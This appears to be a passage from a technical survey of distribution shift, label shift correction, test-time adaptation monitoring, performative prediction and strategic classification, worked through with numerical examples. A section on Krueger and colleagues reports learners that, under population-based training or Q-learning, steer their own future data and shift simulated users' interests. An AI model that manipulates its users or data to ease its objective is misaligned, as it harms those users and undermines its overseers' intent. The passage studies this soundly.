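### Two worlds with the same inputs

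To see how much harm such a change can do, compare two worlds that produce identical images. In the first, the correct label of an image $x$ is $g(x)$, which is 0 or 1. In the second, it is $1-g(x)$. Every prediction is right in one world and wrong in the other, so for any classifier $h$,

$$\text{err}_1(h) + \text{err}_2(h) = \Pr(h \ne g) + \Pr(h \ne 1-g) = 1$$

A classifier that labels 97% of tram lanes as closed has an error of 3% before the change and 97% after it. Random guessing has an error of 50% in both cases, and no classifier can have an error below 50% in both.

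Neither adaptation nor a longer stream helps, because the algorithm receives the same images in both worlds and so ends up with the same weights (or, if it uses random numbers, the same probabilities of each outcome). The unavoidable error depends on how many labels are in doubt. If tram lanes appear in only 4% of the inputs, mistakes on those inputs add a combined 4 percentage points to the two worlds' overall error rates, so they add at least 2 points in the worse world.

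### Why covariate shift is not enough

Covariate shift seems to exclude this problem, since it keeps the correct label of every input fixed. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that it doesn't. They considered a learner with labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and three assumptions that might make its task possible:

- Similar inputs: the source and target inputs are hard to tell apart by any region on which two classifiers in the learner's class $H$ disagree.
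- A shared classifier: some single classifier in $H$ has a low error in both domains.
- Covariate shift: any given input has the same label probabilities in both domains.

The first two are enough together. If $d$ is twice the largest difference in probability that the domains give to any such region, and $\lambda$ is the lowest achievable sum of source and target error, then an earlier result guarantees for every $h$ in $H$ that

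$$|\text{err}_T(h) - \text{err}_S(h)| \le \lambda + d$$

Covariate shift adds nothing to this guarantee, and it can't replace either of the other two assumptions.

Similar inputs and covariate shift are not enough to guarantee successful adaptation. Suppose 2,000 points on a line alternate between source and target, and the learner chooses a threshold that labels everything to its left 1 and everything to its right 0. The shares of source and target points that fall in any interval differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. All source points have the label 0, while the target points could be all 0 or all 1. Covariate shift holds either way, because no point occurs in both domains. The learner can't tell the two cases apart without target labels. A threshold to the left of all the points fits the source perfectly, but it labels every target point correctly in the first case and incorrectly in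 the second.

The theorem extends this to all learners. However much data a learner receives, some labelling satisfies both assumptions and, with probability at least one half, gives the learner a target error of at least 50%. Photographs are much like the points on the line, since two of them almost never match pixel for pixel. To transfer labels from clear images to foggy ones, a method also has to assume that similar images have similar labels. The theory of gradual self-training does this by limiting how far the inputs of each class can move.

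Ben-David and colleagues also examined reweighting, a popular remedy that gives more weight to source examples resembling the target inputs. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their labels are 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else. All the target inputs lie above 0.9. The best threshold for the source data is 0.7, which labels every target input 0. Reweighting uses only the source examples above 0.9, so it labels every target input 1. This cuts the error from 100% to zero if the target labels are 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0. The learner has the same data in both cases, and both can be made consistent with covariate shift by interleaving the source and target points.

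These are worst cases, and unlabelled data can still help in easier ones. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions, the total data required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of that data can be unlabelled target inputs, so the learner needs no more source labels than in ordinary supervised learning.

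### When only the class frequencies change

Label shift is an exception, because a model can correct for it without labels if the assumption holds. Take a test that flags 90% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who don't. If it flags 26% of this month's patients, the prevalence $\pi$ must satisfy

$$0.26 = 0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi), \qquad \pi = \frac{0.26-0.10}{0.90-0.10} = 0.20$$

So 20% of the patients have the disease, although nobody has diagnosed any of them. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extended this old idea from epidemiology to any number of classes and any classifier:

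1. On labelled source data that the classifier was not trained on, measure how often it predicts each class $i$ when the true class is $j$. These rates form a matrix $C$.
2. Measure the share of each predicted class in the unlabelled target data, as a vector $\mu$.
3. Solve $Cq = \mu$ for the true class frequencies $q$.

The method works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated. It requires that the distribution of inputs within each class is unchanged, that the source data include examples of every target class, and that the matrix $C$ is invertible. $C$ is not invertible if the classifier can't distinguish two of the classes at all, and the estimate is unreliable if it distinguishes them poorly. If the classifier flags 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, an error of one percentage point in the share of flagged patients moves the estimated prevalence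 by 1.25 points. If those rates are 55% and 45%, the same error moves the estimate by 10 points.

The new frequencies then correct the individual predictions. If $q_0$ are the source frequencies, the corrected probability of class $y$ is proportional to

$$\frac{q(y)}{q_0(y)}\;p_0(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the prevalence was 5% in training and a patient's predicted risk is 20%. At a prevalence of 20%, the odds of disease are 4.75 times higher, and the patient's risk becomes 54%. (Lipton and colleagues retrain the classifier with these weights, but changing its outputs is cheaper.)

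The correction gives wrong results if the inputs within a class have changed too. Suppose the prevalence is still 5%, but a new scanner makes the test flag 22.6% of healthy patients instead of 10%. The test again flags 26% of all patients, since $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.226 \times 0.95 \approx 0.26$. The method again estimates the prevalence at 20%, four times the true figure, and raises every patient's predicted risk.

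Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the label shift assumption by reweighting the source inputs to the estimated class frequencies and comparing them with the target inputs. If the assumption holds, the two sets should differ by no more than sampling error, so images from a scanner that alters their texture would probably fail the check. But passing doesn't prove that the labels are right, because the inputs could match perfectly even if the labels had changed.

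In practice, class frequencies and inputs often change together. *RLSbench* (2023) tested adaptation methods on data with both changes. The methods often beat the source model when class frequencies were stable, but did worse than it when the frequencies changed a lot. Two corrections made them clearly better than the source model again. The first balances the classes during training, using pseudo-labels for the target data, and the second then reweights the final classifier by the estimated class frequencies. Methods designed specifically to handle both changes together often did no better than the source model.

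### Following class frequencies over time

Class frequencies in a stream can keep changing, so one correction isn't enough. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) updates the model's weights at each step, and its guarantee requires a convex loss. *Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) keeps the model fixed and updates only the estimated frequencies, so the model can be a neural network or a set of decision trees.

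Their method computes an estimate from every input. In the medical example, each flagged patient gives a prevalence estimate of $(1-0.1)/0.8 = 1.125$, and each unflagged patient gives $(0-0.1)/0.8 = -0.125$. Neither number is a possible prevalence, but when 26% of patients are flagged, the estimates average 0.20. An online regression algorithm averages such estimates over periods in which the frequencies seem stable.

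Over $T$ steps, the regret of this method is of order $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ plus a term of order $\sqrt T$, where $V_T$ is the total change in the class frequencies. Baby and colleagues also show that no method can do much better. Besbes and colleagues achieved the same rate with feedback on the learner's losses. This method achieves it without labels during deployment, because under label shift each estimate is correct on average.

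In the experiments, ten unlabelled examples arrived at each of 1,000 steps, and the class frequencies switched at random between two mixtures. The table gives the error in per cent:

| Data | Frozen model | Updated weights (ATLAS, from Bai and colleagues) | Estimated frequencies (Baby and colleagues) | True frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16 | 13 | 10 | 5.4 |
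| Satellite images | 13 | 10 | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| Pictures of clothing | 15 | 12 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| Preprints | 23 | 21 | 19 | 7.7 |

Estimating the class frequencies helped on every dataset, though knowing the true frequencies would have roughly halved the remaining error again. The researchers created the shift by changing the class proportions, so the label-shift assumption held exactly, but it rarely would in a hospital that also buys new scanners.

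*Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (2024) combines frequency estimates with updates to the network's features, and reports that the two contribute about equally. It also covers generalised label shift, a weaker assumption that allows the inputs within a class to change as long as suitable features of those inputs do not.

### Classes the model has never seen

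These methods fail if the list of classes changes. A network trained only on cars and pedestrians has to give a deer one of those labels, and training on that pseudo-label reinforces the error. *GMM-COMET* (Schlachter and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three cases: some known classes disappear, new ones appear, or both. In universal adaptation, the model has to recognise the known classes and label everything else "unknown", without prior information about which case applies.

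Fog makes this harder, because it can push the features of known and unknown objects into the same region. DOCO, which Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Back to Source*, designed for streams with both problems, trains a small prompt and leaves the network's weights unchanged. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Compute the features with the current prompt, and measure how far each input is from the nearest known class.
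2. Split these distances into two clusters, and treat the nearer cluster as known.
3. Update the prompt on the known cluster so that the mean and spread of its features match the source data, while the similarities between its images stay as they were.
4. Apply the updated prompt to the other cluster. If fog affects a deer and a car in the same way, this removes the fog from the deer's features and leaves what makes it unfamiliar.

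Yang and colleagues report that DOCO beats the next-best method by 4.7% on ImageNet-C. Step 2 always produces two clusters, even when the batch contains no unknown objects. In that case, DOCO only learns from fewer images, since it can still give the images it leaves out a known label.

Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Domain Alignment* that DOCO's training goals can all be met while every prediction is wrong. Suppose four equally common classes have features at the top, bottom, left and right of a circle, and a corruption moves every feature to the opposite side. The mean and spread of the features stay the same, and so do the similarities between images. Each image still lies exactly at the centre of a known class, so none looks unfamiliar. But the model assigns every image to the class opposite its own, so the two-worlds problem also arises within the network's features.

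To address this, Bian and colleagues use labelled source images before deployment. They add artificial corruptions to the images and train a small network to correct the corrupted features so that the classifier scores the competing classes as it did on the clean image. During deployment, this network stays frozen and corrects the features while DOCO's prompt continues to adapt. They report improvements on both known and unknown classes. The pairs of clean and corrupted images provide information that the deployment stream lacks, but only about changes that resemble the simulated ones.

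GMM-COMET models each known class as a Gaussian in the feature space of an averaged teacher. It assigns inputs that fit well a pseudo-label from the known classes, labels inputs that fit badly "unknown", and ignores the rest. In tests on three datasets with all three changes to the class list, it was the only method that beat the source model in every case. Schlachter and Yang left out large models such as CLIP, which can sometimes name a class from a description but need far more computation.

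### Correlations that reverse

A model can also rely on a feature that happens to correlate with a class in the source data. Suppose that 95% of cyclists in the training city ride on red lanes, 95% of motorcyclists ride on grey ones, and the two groups are equally common. A classifier that uses only lane colour is 95% accurate there, but only 5% accurate in a city that reverses the colours.

This classifier's outputs would not reveal the problem. Half the lanes in its inputs are still red and half are grey, so it predicts each class as often as before and with the same confidence. Entropy minimisation would make it more confident in its mistakes. A label-shift correction would correctly estimate that half the riders are cyclists and leave the individual predictions unchanged.

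However, the images themselves have changed, because bicycles on grey lanes used to be rare and are now common. A model that also represented the vehicle's shape could detect this, but it would still need some reason to rely on shape over colour. According to Swinnen and Tuytelaars, continual test-time adaptation can perform poorly under shifts in spurious correlations and under label shift.

### Requests that form no sequence of domains

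A public language model may be asked to fix some code, then answer a medical question in Arabic, then write a poem, with a similar mixture from other people a minute later. It therefore has no current domain to adapt to, and an update that helps with code could make the poems worse. The nearest evidence comes from images and is discouraging for simple methods. Tent performed well below the frozen model when Niu and colleagues mixed 15 types of corruption in one stream.

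The usual benchmarks don't test this situation. The survey by Maharana and colleagues largely omits language, and the language benchmark by Liu and colleagues still presents tasks one after another. Results from such sequences don't show whether a model can safely learn from an unsorted stream of requests.

The correct answer to a request can also change while the request stays the same. After an election changes the prime minister, people ask who the prime minister is in the same words as before. If most of the model's sampled answers give the old name, majority voting, as used in TTRL, rewards that name. The model needs a recent document or a correction from someone who knows the result, and more copies of the question won't provide either.

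### What a few labels restore

A few labels can distinguish between explanations that no amount of unlabelled data can separate. In the medical example, 26% of patients were flagged, either because the disease had spread or because the new scanner was misreading healthy patients. If the disease had spread, 69% of the flagged patients are ill, but if the scanner was misreading, only 17% are. Doctors who examine 20 flagged patients should therefore find about 14 who are ill under the first explanation and about 3 under the second, which is enough to tell them apart.

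Detecting smaller changes requires more labels. With labels for 200 randomly chosen inputs, the standard error of an estimated error rate near 15% is about 2.5 points, so a rise from 10% to 15% is barely detectable. Labelling only the inputs the model is uncertain about would miss the tram lanes, because the model is confident about them.

Late labels are still useful, but they describe the past. If prevalence rises by half a percentage point a day and diagnoses take 15 days, an estimate from the newest diagnoses is 7.5 points too low. A hospital could use the late diagnoses to check how often the test flags healthy patients, then use that rate and the share of patients flagged today to estimate today's prevalence.

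Baby and colleagues also study the case in which labels arrive after each prediction. Their method trains on all past examples and weights an example of class $y$ from step $i$ by $\hat q_t(y)/\hat q_i(y)$, the ratio of the class's estimated frequency now to its estimated frequency at step $i$. This keeps old examples useful after the class mixture changes. A variant that keeps training one model on class-balanced samples of past data performed about as well and was 5 to 15 times faster.

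### An alarm for a model that keeps changing

Labels can also tell an operator when to take a model offline. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compare two estimates. One is an upper bound $U$ on the model's error on source data. The other is a lower bound $L_t$ on its average error since deployment, which the operator updates as labels arrive. The alarm sounds when

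$$L_t > U + \epsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase in error that the operator will accept. The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, which holds at all times simultaneously with a chosen probability. An operator can therefore check it after every batch without raising the overall risk of a false alarm.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extended this to models that keep adapting and receive no labels. They replace the unknown error with the model's uncertainty, which is 1 minus its highest class probability. An input counts as suspicious if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold $\lambda_k$, which the method recalculates as the model changes by running each new version on 1,000 labelled source examples. For ordinary classification error, their bound amounts to

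$$\text{average error} \ge (\text{share of suspicious inputs}) - (\text{share of source inputs that were suspicious but correct})$$

Suppose 8% of the source inputs were suspicious but correct, and 35% of the inputs since deployment are suspicious. The average error is then at least 27%, before allowing for sampling error. If the upper bound on the source error is 12% and the tolerance is 5 points, the alarm sounds.

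As long as the average error stays within the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$, which was 20% in the experiments. This guarantee makes no assumption about the kind of shift or the adaptation method, but it requires two conditions. First, the inputs must be independent, which consecutive camera frames are not. Second, averaged over the stream, the share of inputs that are suspicious but correct must not exceed the same share in the source data plus the share of confident mistakes. Checking the second condition requires labels from the stream.

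Schirmer and colleagues had such labels in their experiments, and the condition held nearly everywhere for adapting models. They monitored Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT. On images with severe noise, the alarm sounded within 25 steps for every method. It also sounded for the yearbook portraits, where the error had exceeded the limit. It stayed off for unshifted images and for satellite images whose error rose but remained acceptable. The monitor also detected the failure when a very high learning rate made Tent assign every image to one class, even though the monitor relied on the failing model's outputs.

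The uncertainty-based monitor failed for methods that adapt only the last layer, including STAD, because their uncertainty varied too little between inputs. Distance to the nearest class prototype worked better for these methods. Like DDM, the monitor also reacts slowly after a long stable period. If the error jumps from 10% to 40% after 10,000 batches, the average since deployment passes 15% only after another 2,000 batches.

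The guarantee covers false alarms but can't cover missed changes, as the tram lanes show. The images stay the same when the city opens the lanes, so the probability of an alarm is still at most 20%, although nearly all the predictions about the lanes are now wrong. Labels for twenty images of tram lanes, or the city's traffic notice, would reveal the change.

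## When a model's predictions change its future data

Most guarantees for drifting data assume that the sequence of distributions $P_1, P_2, \dots$ does not depend on which model is in use. This is reasonable when the shift is caused by fog, but it fits poorly for a video site that promotes the videos it expects to be popular. Promotion brings in viewers, and a different model would have promoted different videos, so the sequence depends on the choice of model.

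Perdomo and colleagues therefore replace the sequence with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the data that a model with weights $\theta$ brings about, and define the model's performative risk as its expected loss on those data:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Updating the model's weights changes both its predictions and the outcomes used to score them. The errors that build up in self-training are different, because wrong pseudo-labels change the model but not the real-world outcomes.

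### Retraining that causes its own drift

Suppose the video site forecasts the first-day views of a typical new video as a single number $\theta$, in thousands. A video without promotion gets 1,000 views on average, and the site promotes videos in proportion to the forecast, so the average outcome is $1 + e\theta$. Under squared loss, the best forecast for any fixed set of data is its mean. Retraining therefore gives $\theta_{t+1} = 1 + e\,\theta_t$. Starting from a forecast of 0:

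| Round | Forecast, $e=0.5$ | Average outcome | Gap | Forecast, $e=1.2$ | Average outcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.125 | 3.64 | 5.37 | 1.73 |

With $e = 0.5$, the forecasts approach 2, where a forecast of 2,000 views produces 2,000 views. With $e = 1.2$, they grow until the site runs out of viewers. Retraining causes the drift that it is meant to follow. Under a frozen forecast of 0, the average would have stayed at 1 and so would the gap, so with $e = 1.2$ the frozen model beats every retrained one. An engineer who saw only the data might conclude that the audience was drifting and retrain more often.

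A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model:

$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. For the video site, if the spread of views doesn't depend on the forecast, the performative risk is a constant plus $(1-(1-e)\theta)^2$. The minimum is at $\theta = 1/(1-e)$, which is also the stable point.

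The idea that a public forecast can come true even though it affects the outcome is much older. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed in 1954 that if the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and responds continuously to the forecast, some forecast must equal the outcome it causes (recounted in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). Without continuity, such a forecast may not exist. For example, if all drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a jam is at least 50% and all take it otherwise, no forecast comes true, and the retrained forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

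### A stable model can be worse than another one

Perdomo and colleagues give a case where the stable and optimal models differ. They describe it as a biased coin, but it also works for a bank with two types of applicant, $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. The bank predicts a default probability of $\tfrac12 + \theta x$ and sets interest rates accordingly, which makes the true probability $\tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$. Under squared loss,

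$$\theta_{PS} = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}, \qquad \theta_{PO} = \frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

When $\mu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the stable model correctly predicts that 64.3% of the riskier applicants will default. The optimal model predicts 75%, but 67.5% default. Its probabilities are wrong, but its loss is lower (0.225 against 0.230) because more extreme interest rates make defaults easier to predict. The bank could not have learned this from its records, because the optimal model has a higher loss (0.241) on data collected under the stable model.

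Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of reducing the loss "learning" and "steering". Learning fits the model more closely to the current data, while steering moves the data to where prediction is easier. "Optimal" refers only to the bank's prediction error. The riskier applicants default more often under the optimal model, which is bad for them and probably for the bank too. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) finds that accurate predictions are always possible, however they influence the data, but are often undesirable.

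Stability doesn't show that a model is good either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data are always consistent with the model. The fleet that stops photographing streets wrongly marked as impassable collects no new images of them that could correct the mistake, so retraining preserves it.

### When retraining settles down

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable point. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, then after $k$ rounds

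$$\lVert\theta_k-\theta_{PS}\rVert \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k}\lVert\theta_0-\theta_{PS}\rVert$$

The constants are:

- $\varepsilon$, the sensitivity of the data to the model. Moving the weights by a distance $d$ moves the distribution by at most $\varepsilon d$ in Wasserstein distance.
- $\beta$, the smoothness of the loss. Moving a data point by $d$ changes the gradient of the loss by at most $\beta d$, and the original theorem asks the same for moving the weights.
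- $\gamma$, the strong convexity of the loss, which is a minimum on how sharply it curves upwards around its lowest point.

For the video site, $\varepsilon = e$. The gradient of $(y-\theta)^2$ with respect to $\theta$ is $-2(y-\theta)$, so $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2 and the condition is $e < 1$. At $e = 0.5$, the bound implies that the distance to the stable point halves each round, as it does in the table.

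Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's assumptions is missing. With a linear loss, which has no curvature, the model's parameter can alternate between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data depend on the model. The losses of deep networks are generally not strongly convex in their weights, so the theorem doesn't cover the networks that most adaptation methods update. Later work that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe relaxes this requirement by measuring how sensitive the data are to changes in the model's predictions instead of its weights.

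The condition can also be stricter than necessary. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using the records of 18,357 people. Applicants in the simulation could adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly but failed to converge when they responded strongly. Updating by one gradient step at a time also converged for weak responses, even though none of the settings met the theorem's condition for that method.

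A model that adapts after every input changes its future data more often than one that collects more data between deployments. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that frequent deployment works well when the model's predictions affect the data weakly, but that the model converges faster with less frequent deployment when the effect is strong.

### People who adapt to the decision

The applicants in that simulation change their features to get a better decision, a problem known as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between two players. Jury publishes a classifier, then Contestant sees it and may alter the input at a cost. Contestant receives 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so it alters the input only if doing so costs less than 2.

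Their example is school admission. The number of books in a household correlates with success at school, but parents who know this can buy books that no one reads. Suppose each extra book costs 0.02, families will spend less than 2 to get a child admitted, and the students who do well come from homes with at least 150 books. If the school admits everyone with 150, any family that starts with at least 51 can buy enough to qualify. If it requires 249 instead, a family with 150 books will buy 99 more for 1.98, but a family with 149 would have to spend 2 and won't. The school then admits exactly the right students, but many deserving families have to buy useless books.

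Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal classifier when costs have this simple form, but the problem is NP-hard for general costs. Hardt and colleagues simulated spammers' responses using data about review spam from a Brazilian social network. A classifier that anticipated gaming outperformed a standard one even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were inaccurate.

Buying unread books is gaming, because it changes the feature without changing the student. If the family reads the books and the student learns more, the change is an improvement. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models this distinction by giving each person a visible score and a hidden qualification. Suppose 80% of students from homes with many books succeed, and an equal number of students join that group because their families buy books. If the books go unread and only 40% of the new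 students succeed, the group's success rate falls to 60%, and owning many books becomes a weaker predictor of success. If reading the books raises the new students' success rate to 80%, the relation between books and success still holds, and more students are qualified.

Neither natural drift nor an attack describes this shift well. If the school stopped counting books, families would have no reason to buy unread ones, whereas natural drift would continue. Unlike a spammer, an applicant doesn't necessarily gain from the classifier's mistakes. Hardt and colleagues reject the zero-sum games of earlier work on adversaries because a good student and a good college both benefit from the right decision. A school might even want to publish its criteria if the easiest way to meet them is to learn something.

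The game assumes that people know the classifier and respond perfectly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that its stable points can disappear if even a small fraction of people don't respond strategically. They also note that the rules derived from the game tend to place a heavy burden on the people being judged.

### Learners that gain by shifting their own data

A learner can also steer its data when nobody intended it to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built small tests of when this happens. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended predictions are 0 and 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number makes the first one exactly zero at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected loss now but makes the next step easier.

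Ordinary gradient descent stayed near the intended answer. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often gave the prediction that shifted the data. Each copy still minimised only its current loss, but copies that happened to make their own future data easier to predict scored better and were copied more often.

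A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round, so a learner that maximises only its immediate reward should never cooperate. Population-based training again often produced the unintended behaviour. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also produced it without any population, and kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so cooperation appeared to increase the immediate reward.

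The third experiment simulated a news site. Showing users a topic made them more interested in it, and they came back more often if the top article suited them. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster than ordinary training did, but users' interests also changed faster and further. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training above about 60% accuracy and less below that.

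Krueger and colleagues also rotated the learners among copies of the environment, so that each one's investment benefited another. This mostly worked in the two small tests but not on the news site. Because they built the shift into all three environments, the results aren't evidence of how much real recommenders change their users. The results do show that the training procedure can determine whether a learner exploits such a shift, even when the loss stays the same. A company that repeatedly keeps whichever version of a model scores best on its own users may be selecting in much the same way.

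### Evidence from deployed systems

The best field evidence comes from online search. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) wrote a browser extension that randomly rearranged participants' Google and Bing results. Over five months, it recorded about 57,000 searches by more than 80 people. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. When ads or shopping boxes also appeared, the reduction was 66%. The effect on Bing was larger, but less certain because participants used it less.

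A search engine that treats clicks as a sign of relevance will therefore partly measure its own earlier rankings. The experiment measured only people's immediate response, not what happens after the engine retrains on their clicks.

The study grew out of the European Commission's case against Google for favouring its own shopping service, which led to a fine of €2.42 billion in 2017. It estimates performative power, the largest average change in outcomes that a platform could cause by acting differently:

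$$\text{power} = \max_{a}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\,\lvert y_i(a)-y_i(a_0)\rvert$$

Here $a_0$ is the current arrangement of results, $a$ is any alternative, and $y_i(a)$ is the outcome of search $i$ under arrangement $a$, such as 1 if the user clicks a particular result and 0 otherwise. The definition takes the largest effect over all alternatives, so testing any one of them gives a lower bound on that effect.

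The effect is smaller in advertising. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier observational study in which an ad received 0.0048 more clicks per view in the first position than in the second, an increase of about 21%.

There is less evidence from outside online platforms. The credit experiment by Perdomo and colleagues uses real records but simulates the applicants' response with a formula. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of job training, which improves people's chances of finding work and so changes the outcome a model predicts. A system that warns schools about likely dropouts should also make its own predictions less accurate if it works. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reports that field experiments on automated decisions are still at an early stage and that few are of high quality. In its simulations of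 judges, the measured benefit of a model changes with the model's warning threshold.

### Measuring the effect by randomising

Passive records often can't show whether a model caused a change. At $e = 0.5$, the video site's successive forecasts were 0, 1 and 1.5, and its average views were 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Natural audience growth could have produced the same averages even if the forecasts had no effect, and the forecasts would also have been the same, because retraining sets each new forecast to the previous average.

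The site can distinguish the two explanations by randomising which forecast it uses. On the third day, it could use the old forecast of 0 for a randomly chosen half of the videos and 1.5 for the rest. If the audience grew by itself, both groups average 1.75. If promotion is responsible, the averages are 1 and 1.75, and dividing the difference by 1.5 gives $e = 0.5$. With 200 videos in each group and a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the difference is 0.2, so a difference of 0.75 would be easy to distinguish from chance.

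Similarly, if a model always gives the same prediction for the same features, it can be impossible to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the features using records of individual predictions. Krueger and colleagues mention a medical model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients had done better because hospitals had treated them more aggressively, so treating them less based on the model's predictions would have been dangerous.

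Switching a model off for some users may not be practical when other software depends on it. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, propose adding a little noise instead:

1. Compute the prediction $\hat y^{(t)}$, and deploy $\hat y^{(t)} + \nu$, where $\nu$ is random noise with mean zero.
2. Record the model's next prediction for the same case, $\hat y^{(t+1)}$.
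3. Estimate the feedback as $\hat b = \text{Cov}(\hat y^{(t+1)}, \nu)\,/\,\text{Var}(\nu)$.

Successive predictions can be correlated without feedback, because a popular page is likely to stay popular whatever the model predicts. The noise, however, is independent of everything else, so it can be related to the next prediction only through the model's effect on the world. The standard error of $\hat b$ is about $\sigma_{\hat y}/(\sigma_\nu\sqrt n)$, where $\sigma_{\hat y}$ and $\sigma_\nu$ are the standard deviations of the next prediction and the noise. With $\sigma_{\hat y} = 0.5$, $\sigma_\nu = 0.1$ and 100,000 cases, it is 0.016, small enough to detect a feedback of 0.05. In a pilot on a search engine's records, Wager and colleagues recovered the approximate shape of feedback that they had simulated.

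The measured effect also depends on which comparison is made. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates the effect of deploying a model from the effect of retraining it. Deploying the video site's model doubled the average number of views, but retraining has no effect once the forecast has settled at 2. An experiment that compared only the last two versions would therefore miss the effect of deployment.

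Randomising individual users works for search because one person's clicks rarely affect another's within a short time. It works badly for traffic. If half the drivers receive a jam warning and avoid a road, the road clears for the other half too, so comparing congestion between the groups shows no effect. Randomising whole cities or days avoids much of this problem but gives fewer independent comparisons. The experiment must also last as long as the response takes, which may be seconds for a click and years for a loan.
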